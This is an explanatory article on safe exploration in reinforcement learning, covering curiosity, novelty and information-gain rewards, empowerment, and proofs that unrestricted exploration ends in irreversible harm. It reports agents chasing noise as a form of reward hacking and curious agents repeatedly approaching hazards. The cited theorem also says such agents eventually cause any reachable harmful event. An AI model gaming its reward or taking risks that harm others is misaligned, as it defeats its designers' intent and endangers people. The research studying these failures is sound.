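# Safe-set exploration as a bound on information-seeking in agents

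## How agents are made to seek information, and why that can be dangerous

Safe exploration is the machine learning problem of how to let a system learn by trial and error when some of the trials could do serious harm. It comes up wherever a learning system acts on machines or people, for instance when a robot learns to fly or a program adjusts a medical treatment. Safe-set exploration is one family of solutions. It has to restrain a tendency to seek out the unfamiliar, which engineers build into learning systems on purpose.

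The usual setting is reinforcement learning, where the system that learns and acts is called the *agent*. At each step the world is in some *state*, the agent picks an *action*, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the *reward*. For a warehouse robot, the state might be its position and battery charge, the action a movement, and the reward one point per delivered parcel. A *policy* is the rule that gives an action for each state. Learning means finding a policy that maximizes total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones.

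The agent learns from data it gathers itself, and Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that this often limits how well it ends up performing. If it always repeats the best action it has found, it may never find a better one, but if it keeps trying new things, it gives up reward it could have had. Researchers call this the exploration-exploitation trade-off.

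The crudest way to explore is to act at random now and then. That can work in small problems, but it is slow in large ones, and Amin and colleagues add that a randomly acting robot may pick unsafe actions repeatedly. Directed exploration is far more efficient because it uses what the agent has already seen to steer it towards places it has rarely visited or could learn from. It also changes the risk, because it can steer the agent straight towards hazards that a random explorer would only reach by chance.

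### Novelty, prediction error and information gain

Most directed methods work by adding a second reward. The *extrinsic* reward is the one a designer writes for the task. An *intrinsic* reward is one that the agent computes from its own learning or experience. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, borrow an illustration from psychology: one student does the mathematics homework because it is interesting, another does it for the grade. The agent then maximises a weighted sum,

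total reward = α × intrinsic reward + β × extrinsic reward,

and a designer may set either weight to zero. An *exploration drive* is any part of an agent's objective that values novelty or information for its own sake, and three formulas account for most of the drives in use.

*Novelty* rewards count visits. If N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, the bonus is

c / √N(s, a),

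where c is a constant. The square root comes from statistics, since uncertainty about an average shrinks at that rate. The hundredth visit therefore earns a tenth of what the first one did.

Plain counting breaks down in large worlds, where hardly any state occurs twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*. Their agent keeps a model of how probable each screen of a video game is. Let ρ be the probability that the model gives to a screen before the agent sees it, and ρ′ the probability after one more sighting. The pseudo-count is

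ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

If one more sighting raises the probability from 1 in 100 to 2 in 101, the pseudo-count is 1. If the sighting barely changes the probability, the screen is familiar and the pseudo-count is large. With this bonus, the agent learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a trap-filled game in which most earlier agents had scored close to zero.

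*Prediction-error* rewards, often called curiosity, need a model that forecasts what the agent will observe next. The reward is the size of the surprise:

−log p(next observation | current observation, action).

In practice, this reward is usually the squared distance between forecast and outcome. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) set the extrinsic weight to zero and trained agents on this reward alone in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games. Their best variant collected more game points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, although it never received the score during training. They suspect that this result is partly due to the games' design, because a well-made game keeps showing new things to a player who does well.

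*Information gain* is the most principled of the drives. The agent holds beliefs about how the world works, in the form of probabilities over possible values of some unknown θ. An observation shifts those beliefs, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, gives the size of the shift. The agent has to choose before it sees the outcome, so it averages over the outcomes it considers possible:

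expected information gain = average over outcomes of KL(beliefs after ‖ beliefs before).

Suppose a button either always opens a door or always does nothing, and an agent considers both equally likely. By pressing it once, the agent learns which is true and gains log 2, or about 0.69 nats, of information (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). It gains nothing from a second press, or from tossing a coin it already knows to be fair, even though it can't predict each toss.

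Novelty and information gain are closely related. Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for the models they consider, the information gain from seeing a state is never more than one divided by its pseudo-count. A bonus of one over the square root of the pseudo-count shrinks more slowly, so it makes the agent explore at least as much. They also cite an earlier result by Kolter and Ng that no bonus that shrinks as fast as 1/N, where N is the visit count, can guarantee near-optimal learning. Guaranteeing near-optimal learning therefore takes more exploration than information gain alone would produce, so the theory can't be relied on to restrain exploration.

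### The noisy TV

Rewarding an agent for prediction error has a well-known flaw. If the agent watches a television showing random static, it can never predict the next image, so the reward never runs out. Burda and colleagues tested this by placing a TV in a nine-room virtual maze and giving agents an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though in long enough runs the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal reliably.

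The agent has confused epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove, with aleatoric uncertainty, which is irreducible noise. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) splits a model's expected squared error into noise, bias and variance. A good explorer should seek out the variance, because further experience can reduce it, but the agent observes only the total error. The paper's remedy is to have the agent also predict how noisy each transition will be and subtract that prediction from its reward.

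An older remedy rewards the decrease in an agent's error after a training step instead of the error itself. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) traces both kinds of reward to papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. Static gives no lasting decrease in error, so the reward for watching it fades. Hou, An and Du (2025) developed a modern version in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, but they still describe robust exploration around noise as an open problem, partly because most filters need a lot of data before they can tell noise from novelty. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) treats the noisy TV as a case of reward hacking, in which an agent collects its reward without doing what the reward was for, because watching static adds nothing to the value of the agent's information.

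Expected information gain avoids the trap by definition. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as the total unpredictability of the next state minus the unpredictability that would remain if the agent knew the dynamics exactly. For static, the two are equal, so the gain is zero. Caron and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the gain fades to zero as data accumulate. They then tested this on Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb out of a valley. With added noise, prediction error levelled off at a positive value while information gain fell towards zero.

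In the second experiment on the task, agents planned ahead with a learned model. When the noise was uneven, planners that sought information gain solved the task in 18 of 20 runs, in fewer than 1,000 steps. Planners that sought raw unpredictability solved it in 8 runs. A random agent covered less than 40% of the possible states in the same time.

All this work helps agents find what they can learn, but it doesn't address whether learning it is safe. A noisy TV wastes the agent's time. An open stairwell is learnable, and a wheeled robot would learn a lot from a single fall. Filtering out noise leaves the robot's bonus for exploring the stairwell intact and removes a distraction that might have kept it away from the edge.

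### Gaussian processes and the value of one measurement

To calculate how much it would learn from one trial, an agent needs a model that gives an uncertainty for every prediction. Many safe-set methods use a *Gaussian process*. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) gives the formulas these methods draw on.

Let f(x) be an unknown quantity that depends on an input x. In one of their examples x is a place in a building and f(x) the temperature there; x could equally be a controller setting on a drone. A measurement returns f(x) plus some noise. The *prior* is what the model assumes before any data: at each input, f(x) follows a bell curve with mean 0 and, in the simplest case, variance 1. The *kernel* k(x, x′) fixes how strongly the values at two inputs go together. A common choice is

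k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²),

where ℓ, the length-scale, is roughly the distance over which f changes appreciably. Nearby inputs have a kernel value close to 1 and distant ones close to 0.

Data turn the prior into a *posterior*, with a mean μ(x), the best prediction, and a variance v(x), the remaining uncertainty:

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here y lists the readings, σ² is the noise variance, K holds the kernel values between measured inputs, k(x) holds those between x and the measured inputs, and I is the identity matrix. After a single reading y₁ at x₁ the formulas shrink to

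μ(x) = k(x, x₁) y₁ / (1 + σ²) and v(x) = 1 − k(x, x₁)² / (1 + σ²).

If the noise variance is 0.01 and the reading is 1, the prediction at the measured input is 0.99 and the variance there drops from 1 to about 0.01. One length-scale away, the prediction is 0.60 and the variance is 0.64. Three length-scales away, the variance is 0.9999, almost the same as before the measurement.

*Confidence bounds* are lower and upper limits around the prediction, μ(x) ± √β √v(x), that contain the true value with a stated probability. Srinivas and colleagues proved that for a finite list of D options the choice

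β = 2 log(D t² π² / 6δ)

makes the bounds hold for every option and in every round t at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. That is a lot to ask, and the bounds are correspondingly wide. With 1,000 options and a 10% chance of failure, they start at 4.4 standard deviations either side and reach 6.9 by round 1,000. A textbook 95% interval for one quantity needs about 2. In their own experiments the authors got better results after dividing β by five, which brings 4.4 down to about 2. For an optimiser, whose errors cost only time, that is a sensible economy. If the bounds have to certify that a trial is safe, the same economy gives up the proof.

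The proof also requires the kernel to suit the function. f must either be a random draw from the assumed Gaussian process or have a bounded *RKHS norm*, which measures how complex a function is relative to the kernel. In the second case, β has a different, larger form that depends on the bound.

The information gain from one measurement now has a short formula:

gain = ½ log(1 + v(x) / σ²).

With a noise variance of 0.01, an untried input with variance 1 gives ½ log 101, or about 2.31 nats of information, while a well-tried input with variance 0.01 gives ½ log 2, or about 0.35 nats. An agent that maximises information will choose the untried input, which gives nearly seven times as much.

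The basic problem with the formula is that it has no term for harm. It also has no term for the readings. Suppose f is a safety quantity, such as the margin before a part breaks, and an option counts as unsafe if f is below a *safety threshold* of 0. An agent has tested three settings in increasing order. In one case, the readings were 0.9 each time. In another, they were 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and an engineer would stop there. But v(x) depends only on where the agent measured, so with the kernel held fixed, the fourth setting has the same information value in both cases.

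### Choosing the most informative experiment

Statisticians faced the same question well before anyone built curious agents. *Experimental design* is the study of which measurements to take. Its Bayesian branch goes back to 1956, when, according to *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*, Dennis Lindley used information theory to compare experiments meant only to gain knowledge. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) sets out the current form. The experimenter starts with a prior over the unknown θ and a simulator that predicts outcomes for each possible design, then chooses the design with the highest expected information gain. In the adaptive version, the experimenter runs that experiment, updates their beliefs about θ, and repeats the calculation to choose the next one. Psychologists, physicists and neuroscientists have all used the approach.

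With a Gaussian process, the procedure is simply to measure wherever the variance is largest. Srinivas and colleagues point out that this step-by-step rule is guaranteed to gather at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the information that the best possible set of measurements would. They also note that the rule does not depend on the values observed, so one could plan every measurement before taking the first. This is harmless for temperature sensors in an office, where the worst a poorly chosen sensor can do is drain some battery.

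Such a procedure is safe in a laboratory largely because people draw up the list of designs it may choose from. A pharmacologist, for example, leaves out the lethal doses before the algorithm starts. An agent exploring an unfamiliar environment has no such list, or has one that nobody has checked.

A designer could subtract a penalty for expected harm from the information gain, since Rainforth and colleagues define Bayesian design broadly enough to include other measures of an experiment's worth. But the penalty requires predicting the harm of untried options, where predictions are weakest. With little data, the model's estimate of harm depends mostly on the assumptions in its prior. A large enough information gain can also outweigh the penalty, so the agent could still choose an option that it predicts will be harmful.

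### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Exploration is dangerous mainly because some mistakes are permanent. Much of the theory of exploration assumes that an agent can always try a bad option, record the result and carry on. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) calls an environment *ergodic* if some policy leads from any state to any other. Informally, this means that "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". The paper observes that almost all exploration methods assume ergodicity as a harmless technical condition, but that it rarely holds in practical problems. Its example is a robot helicopter learning to fly. If the helicopter crashes, it cannot recover on its own, so no policy can get it flying again.

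A novice with a model helicopter, Moldovan and Abbeel write, lifts it barely off the ground, puts it down, and for a long time stays low enough to cut the power and land safely. Nothing in an algorithm that simply favours rarely visited states makes it take the same precaution. Such an algorithm especially favours states from which there is no return, because an agent with one life visits such a state at most once, so until then the visit count is zero and the novelty bonus is at its maximum. In a simulator the count can build up because the programmer resets the world after each crash, but a real helicopter has to be replaced.

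Average reward per trip can hide the long-term effect of losing the agent. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but runs through a crowd, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip and the safe one 80, so the direct route looks better on a single trip. But a robot taking it has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips, and its expected lifetime total is about 8,900 points. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and continues to earn points.

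(The word "ergodic" has several meanings in this literature. Baumann and colleagues apply it to rewards, when the long-run average for one agent equals the average over many agents at one moment. For exploration the meaning that counts is the ability to get back.)

The delivery robot at least has the 1% figure to work with. An explorer usually has no such figure for the places it has not been, and its exploration drive rewards it most for going there. Safe-set exploration keeps the drive but restricts the agent's options. The agent starts with a few options that people already know to be safe, and it may try a new one only when its data show that the option is safe even in the worst case consistent with those data. Each measurement inside this safe set can show that more options are safe, so the set grows as the agent learns.

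## Simulations of curious agents near hazards

The case against unchecked curiosity has so far rested on reward formulas, but several groups have also observed curious agents near simulated hazards. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, built a small grid world and counted each agent's discoveries and deaths.

### Lava, ice and walls

The agent in this world can move forward, turn left or turn right. Walls block it. It slips on ice, so it can't control where it ends up there. Lava kills it and ends the episode, after which it restarts in the upper right corner. To leave that corner, it has to pass a bottleneck of walls and lava. It can reach a larger open area at the bottom right by a shortcut over the ice or by a longer, more reliable route.

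The grid gave no points, so the agents had only their intrinsic rewards. Mantiuk and colleagues compared novelty, information gain and *empowerment*, which measures control. Empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's action and the state that follows. Roughly, it is high if someone who saw only the outcome could tell which of many actions the agent had taken. The researchers also tested the sum and the product of information gain and empowerment. Each agent ran for 10,000 steps in each of five random rounds.

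The paper plots discoveries and deaths as curves without stating totals, so it gives only a ranking of the agents. The agent that sought only information gain discovered the most but died often, because it kept trying to perfect its predictions on the ice and slipped from there into the lava. The empowerment agent stayed in its starting state and never died. The agent that received the sum of the two rewards explored most of the grid, avoided the ice once it recognised that it had no control there, and discovered more states per death. On their conference poster, Mantiuk and colleagues describe the combination as exploring better than empowerment alone and more safely than information gain alone.

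Information gain led the agent onto the ice because the odds of a slip can be learned, but only over many trials. Suppose a patch of ice sends the agent left or right with equal probability. The agent needs about 400 slips to estimate those odds to within five percentage points, whereas it learns nearly everything about a floor tile from one step. Caron and colleagues proved that information gain fades to zero over pure noise, but next to lava the agent can die many times before that happens.

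The agent's world model was also very simple. It stored each position and direction separately, so falling into one lava cell taught it nothing about the others. An agent that could recognise lava by its colour would presumably have died less often. Safe-set methods depend on this kind of generalisation, since they use measurements of one option to judge whether neighbouring options are safe.

The results weakened when Mantiuk and colleagues switched to Dreamer, an agent that sees the grid as images and has to learn a compressed description of the world while exploring. Over a million steps, the empowerment agent covered its whole starting room but still didn't get past the bottleneck. Combining the rewards still helped, though the authors call the effect "less pronounced". The reason is hard to identify because the rewards had changed too. Predicting information gain in advance would have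 taken too much computation, so the authors measured it after each step, and they calculated empowerment as if the agent acted at random.

They then trained Dreamer agents in four simpler kinds of grid, each either harmful or harmless and either predictable or random, and tested them on new layouts with an ordinary task reward. Novelty and information gain worked best in the predictable grids, empowerment worked best in the random ones, and the combinations generally did at least as well as any single reward. During training, the novelty agent unexpectedly collected its reward without moving around much, because its learned description of the world kept shifting slightly and familiar places continued to count as new. A reward based on what an agent has learned can therefore fail when that learning drifts, and a designer would have to allow for this in any agent more complex than the tabular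 one.

### Empowerment as a counterweight

The empowerment agent's caution follows from the formula. On floor it knows well, its three actions lead to three different states, so its empowerment is log 3, or about 1.10 nats, the most that three actions allow. If every action on the ice leads to the same random mix of outcomes, empowerment there is zero. It is also zero for a dead agent, whose actions change nothing.

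An untried cell scores zero empowerment, the same as the ice. The agent's model starts by treating all outcomes of all actions as equally likely, so the agent can't tell its actions apart until it has tried them. Safe-set methods also treat the unknown as dangerous, but they can use existing data to show that the next option is safe. Empowerment has no way to do this, so the agent stays in its corner.

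Empowerment works much better when the agent already knows the hazards. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), an agent lived in a world of blocks that it could pick up and put down, and being next to lava killed it. Before each move, it simulated 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions from every state it could move to, counted the different places they reached, and chose the move with the highest count. A dead agent reaches only one place, so death scored zero (log 1) and the designers needed no separate penalty.

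When a stream of lava cut the world in two, the agent usually built a bridge over it and crossed. When lava spread across the whole surface, the agent built an island, dug a roofed cave or dammed the flow, and in about 50 trials it never died. However, unlike the information-seeker in the grid, which died finding out that lava kills, this agent already had an exact model of its world, including how lava spreads and what it does.

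The block world also showed that empowerment doesn't account for whether an agent can return from the places it reaches. For an agent that couldn't climb, the measure still counted places the agent could reach by digging down. The paper mentions a variant, "sustainable empowerment", that adds *returnability* by counting only states from which the agent could get back to an earlier one.

Valuing control can also make an agent pass up information it needs. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between keeping a display, whose digits it controls with buttons, and inspecting the machine, which leaves the display off but reveals whether the alarm will ever ring. The paper proves that every policy that maximises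 long-run average empowerment skips the inspection. If the alarm announced a fire, the agent would have given up its only advance warning to keep control of the display.

There is some evidence that control matters to human explorers. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) let adults and children play Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes without giving them a goal. Players who achieved more also scored higher on empowerment, a measure of control, and on the variety of states they visited, but not on information gain. The link with empowerment is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers summed empowerment over all the states a player had tried, so anyone who explored more would tend to score higher. They suggest that variety may be the better guide early in exploration and control later.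 An agent that can die would then explore most boldly when it knows least about what could kill it.

### Skulls and laser gates

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game in which pseudo-counts had taken an agent through 15 rooms, the player must collect keys and open doors while avoiding death traps (*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, 2026). Losing a life does not lower the score. According to *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016), this is largely why an agent trained on the score learned to fetch the first key but not to avoid monsters.

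*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced a new curiosity reward for agents. One neural network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict them. The intrinsic reward is the second network's error, which is large on unfamiliar screens. The first network always produces the same output for the same screen, so random events don't make the target itself unpredictable. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

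"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" reports that once an agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge* had collected all the points it knew how to get reliably, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. It behaved similarly in *Pitfall!*. A possible explanation, according to the paper, is that dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rarer in the agent's past experience than safer ones. The paper's plot of the exploration bonus over one episode is consistent with this, as four of the labeled spikes coincide with losing a life and eight with a narrow escape from an enemy.

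Dangerous places may also stay rare in an agent's records. Visits to them tend to be short, because the agent either leaves or dies, so the records fill up with safe places and the bonus for the dangerous ones declines slowly. But the evidence for the behaviour itself is only descriptive. The researchers don't report how often it happened or how often it ended in death.

### When death is boring

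In a large-scale study, Burda and colleagues found that curiosity can teach an agent to stay alive. They first removed the signal that tells an agent an episode is over, because with that signal an agent could seem curious when it was only prolonging the episode. In *Breakout*, a game in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, an agent that receives the signal can reach a high score when its only reward is one point per step survived. Without the signal, death is like any other event to the agent, which has a reason to avoid it only when what follows is boring.

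Dying usually showed a curious agent little that was new, because it sent the agent back to the start of the game, which it had seen many times and could predict well. In *Breakout*, the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated as the ball hits more of them, and losing the last life resets it to the familiar full wall, so the agent learned to keep playing. In *Pong*, a table-tennis game, OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* reports that a curious agent tried to prolong the game rather than win, even against the built-in opponent.

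In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) describe an agent that played *Super Mario Bros.* without any reward from the game. It learned to kill or dodge enemies and to avoid fatal events, and it got through more than 30% of the first level. Their explanation is that an agent that dies early sees only a small part of the game and runs out of new things to see. Burda and colleagues say that earlier experiments of this kind had neglected the end-of-episode signal, so part of the Mario agent's caution may have come from that signal.

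A rough calculation reconciles the skulls with the survival. Suppose a dangerous move offers an extra bonus b over a safe one and kills the agent with probability p. Let F be the total bonus the agent can still expect if it survives, and R the total it can expect after a restart. Leaving out discounting, the dangerous move is worth taking when

b > p × (F − R).

Suppose the agent is far into the game, with F = 50 and R = 20, and a dangerous move carries a 10% risk of death. The move must offer an extra bonus of more than 3 to attract the agent, so if it offers only 1, curiosity keeps the agent away. Once the agent has seen nearly everything it can reach and F has dropped to 21, any extra bonus above 0.1 is enough, so the same move attracts it.

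This fits the timing of the skull behaviour, which appeared when the agent had run out of points to collect. The random-network agent treated future game points as lost at "game over", but not future novelty, and by then few points were left to lose. Burda and colleagues chose to keep counting future novelty after a game over because their agents found more rooms that way. They compare the agent to a player attempting a tricky manoeuvre to reach a secret room, for whom the real penalty of a game over is having to replay the beginning.

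### What free restarts leave out

All these agents were restarted after dying. The discovery-to-death ratio in the grid world is therefore a measure for agents that can die repeatedly. For an agent with one life, a more useful measure would be how much it discovered before its first death, which the ratio doesn't show. Two agents could each find 100 states and die once, and so have the same ratio, even if one died on its tenth step and the other on its last. Without a restart, the first would have found at most a handful of states.

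The games also return a dead agent to familiar ground, and the survival result depends on this. A robot that falls down a stairwell stays somewhere it has never been instead of reappearing at its charging station. If its sensors still work, they give readings it has never had, so it would receive a curiosity reward for the fall.

Permanent death should make a curious agent more careful, but only if the agent plans over its whole life and knows p. With R = 0, such an agent deep in the game would need an extra bonus of more than 5 instead of 3. The simulated agents learned p by dying. Most of the random-network experiments ran 128 copies of the game in parallel for almost 2 billion frames, more than a year of play at normal speed, and whatever those agents knew about skulls came from that experience. An agent with one life can't learn p this way, because it needs an estimate before its first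 fatal mistake.

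## Proofs that unlimited exploration ends in irreversible harm

The curious agents in simulations could die many times and start again. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers an agent that can't restart and that explores enough to guarantee optimal behaviour in the long run in any environment. It proves that, under one assumption about the agent's surroundings, the agent will with probability 1 either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so ("incapacitation").

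*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest version of the difficulty, the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to know which is which. No learning method can guarantee a good result here, so theorists usually settle for a weaker guarantee.

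### Optimal in the long run

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined the guarantee that the theorem uses. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the agent's environment can be anything whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, including one that changes its rules over time or never shows the same state twice. The *value* of a policy at some point in its history is a weighted average of the rewards still to come. With the usual discounting it is

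value = (1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …),

where γ lies between 0 and 1. An agent that will receive the maximum reward at every future step has a value of 1.

A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if the gap between its value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero, with probability 1, in every environment in the class. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of that gap over the agent's lifetime shrinks to zero. Suppose one lever pays out two-thirds of the time and a second lever pays out one-third of the time. A strongly optimal agent's probability of pulling the better lever must approach 1, while a weakly optimal agent can keep returning to the worse lever forever, as long as the fraction of its pulls spent there shrinks to zero.

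Both definitions judge an agent only from its current situation onward. Lattimore and Hutter point out that an agent that enters an inescapable "hell" then counts as optimal, since no other policy would do better from there. Plaut and colleagues consider this a poor standard for high-stakes uses, because a robotic vehicle can't make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards. But the leniency makes the theorem stronger. Researchers already knew that agents built to do nearly as well as was possible *from the start* fall into traps where traps exist. Cohen and colleagues showed that agents meeting the much weaker standard also come to irreversible harm.

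The assumption about the environment, called *No Heaven*, is that no course of action brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to 1. The agent may still receive maximum reward infinitely often, but not for nearly all of the future it cares about. Without the assumption, an agent could learn that its designers had decided to give it near-maximal reward permanently, and it could then safely stop exploring.

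The theorem also requires a definition of opportunity. An event is *accessible infinitely often* if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed course of action could cause the event. That course of action must last a fixed number of steps and cause the event with at least a fixed probability ε above zero. For example, if a wheeled robot keeps passing the top of a staircase, and speeding past would send it over the edge one time in a thousand, its destruction is accessible infinitely often, with ε = 0.001. If no such situation keeps recurring, the event has become inaccessible.

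For a strongly optimal agent in an environment without a heaven, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. For a weakly optimal agent, the result is slightly weaker because it requires the situation to recur in a positive fraction of all time steps. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destruction" undefined, since the theorem holds for any event. It therefore also covers harm to others. For example, if the robot keeps having chances to flood the building, it will eventually do so.

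### Why an optimal learner tries everything

The proof first shows that the agent tries every behaviour infinitely often. Suppose instead that the robot speeds past the stairs exactly 50 times and never again. A second environment could work exactly like the real one until the 51st attempt, after which every reward is 1 forever. This environment is absurd but computable, since it needs only the program for the real environment and a counter, so the agent must be optimal there too.

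The robot never makes the 51st attempt, so its experience is the same in both environments. In the second one, the best achievable value is 1 every time the robot passes the stairs, because endless maximum reward is one attempt away. Its own value is the same as in the real environment, where the No Heaven assumption keeps it below 1 by some margin. The gap never closes, so the robot isn't optimal in the second environment, which contradicts the guarantee. The same argument works for any number of attempts.

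The proof extends to behaviours of several steps by induction. If the agent performs the first step of a behaviour infinitely often, it is infinitely often one step away from completing the first two. An imagined environment that rewards completing both then forces the agent to complete them infinitely often as well. The same argument can be repeated for behaviours of any length.

The rest is short. Each separate attempt causes the event with probability at least ε, so the probability that it still hasn't happened after N attempts is at most

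(1 − ε)^N.

With ε = 0.001, this probability is 37% after 1,000 attempts and about 1 in 22,000 after 10,000. An optimal agent makes infinitely many attempts, so the probability tends to zero.

One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and didn't try, though it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out. Aslanides (2017) had earlier argued informally in *AIXIjs*, crediting Jan Leike, that where there may be traps, an agent can't be asymptotically optimal unless it explores so boldly that it eventually falls into them.

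### Three agents that try everything

Cohen and colleagues discuss three agents that meet one of the two standards and note that all three try everything, even in environments that contain a heaven.

The *Thompson sampling* agent is weakly optimal. It picks an environment at random from those it considers possible, weighted by their current probability, and acts as if that environment were the real one. It then repeats this for longer and longer intervals. The probability of the true environment never converges to zero, so the agent picks it infinitely often and becomes thoroughly familiar with the best policy. The agent also picks false environments in which another policy would do better, and it has to try that policy to rule them out.

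*BayesExp* is also weakly optimal. It normally maximises expected reward, but whenever the expected information gain from exploring exceeds a threshold, it acts for a while as a *knowledge-seeking agent*, which ignores reward and chooses whatever will change its beliefs most. Over time, the threshold falls and the periods of exploration get longer.

*Inq*, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, comes from an earlier paper, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. It plans maximally informative "expeditions" of every length. At each step, the probability that it follows a given expedition of m steps is

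min{ 1 / (m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain },

where η is a constant. The agent never commits to a whole expedition, so it has to choose each step of it separately. For a three-step expedition that probability is at most 1/36 per step, or about 1 in 47,000 for all three. Lattimore and Hutter had proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly optimal. Inq avoids this by acting randomly, which lets its probability of exploring fall to zero while it still explores infinitely often. The guarantee requires that the agent doesn't become ever more farsighted as it ages.

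Inq's exploration fades because its prior has finite *entropy*, a measure of total initial uncertainty, and an agent can't expect to learn more than it was uncertain about. If the prior contains 100 bits of entropy, the agent can expect to gain at most 100 bits of information over its whole life, enough for 1,000 expeditions that each yield a tenth of a bit.

That limits the information an agent gains, but not the harm it does. A fatal expedition may yield only a fraction of a bit. The limit is also too weak to guarantee that exploration ends. For one-step expeditions, the 2019 proof shows that the *squares* of the exploration probabilities have a finite sum. Probabilities of 1/t at step t satisfy this, since their squares add up to about 1.64, but the probabilities themselves add up to infinity, so the agent never stops exploring. If each exploratory step had a 1% chance of killing such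 an agent, its chance of surviving t steps would be roughly t^(−0.01). That chance would be 87% for a million steps and 50% for 10³⁰ steps, and it would keep falling toward zero.

The newest agent of this kind never reduces its rate of exploration. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe AIQI, which predicts the long-term reward of each action directly instead of modelling its environment. It guarantees a value within a chosen tolerance of the optimum in the long run, and it acts at random at a fixed rate forever. For a tolerance of 0.1 and γ = 0.99, their theorem allows up to 1 random action in 10,000. At that rate, with four actions to choose from, AIQI would take any particular one at least once in 40,000 steps on average. If one of the four were always fatal, AIQI's chance of surviving 40,000 steps would be at most 37%. Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers agents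 that approach the optimum exactly, but constant randomness leads to the same result more directly, because any fixed-length sequence of actions has a fixed chance of occurring each time the situation arises.

Cohen and colleagues also ran approximations of Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq in a 10 × 10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps. Each cell contained a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The agents initially considered each cell equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap, so they expected traps to be common. They still explored until they fell into traps, and over 20 runs they received less reward on average than Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a trusted mentor. During an exploratory step, BayesExp and Inq seek only information gain, so they ignore the −30 reward.

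### Whether the risk buys the most knowledge

Such risks might be acceptable if they yielded the most knowledge available. Viteri and colleagues tested other intrinsic rewards on their alarm machine, the example in which a reward for control can make an agent skip an informative inspection. They compared policies using a criterion that doesn't depend on any of those rewards. One policy explores at least as well as another if its history is enough to imitate the other's. Someone with only the first policy's history and a source of random numbers must be able to generate histories whose probabilities match the second policy's as closely as desired, in every world that might be the real one.

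In the alarm machine, inspecting passes this test against every other policy. An agent that inspects gives up the display, but the display follows a known random rule, so anyone can simulate it afterwards. Skipping the inspection fails the test because, however long the agent has waited without hearing the alarm, it may still ring later or may never ring, and the best imitation of the inspection's answer is a coin toss.

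Two of the most common drives lead the agent to choose the worse policy because the display, like a noisy TV, keeps producing varied symbols. If the agent adds up a count-based bonus over 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the total skips the inspection. A reward for surprise gives the same result at every discount rate.

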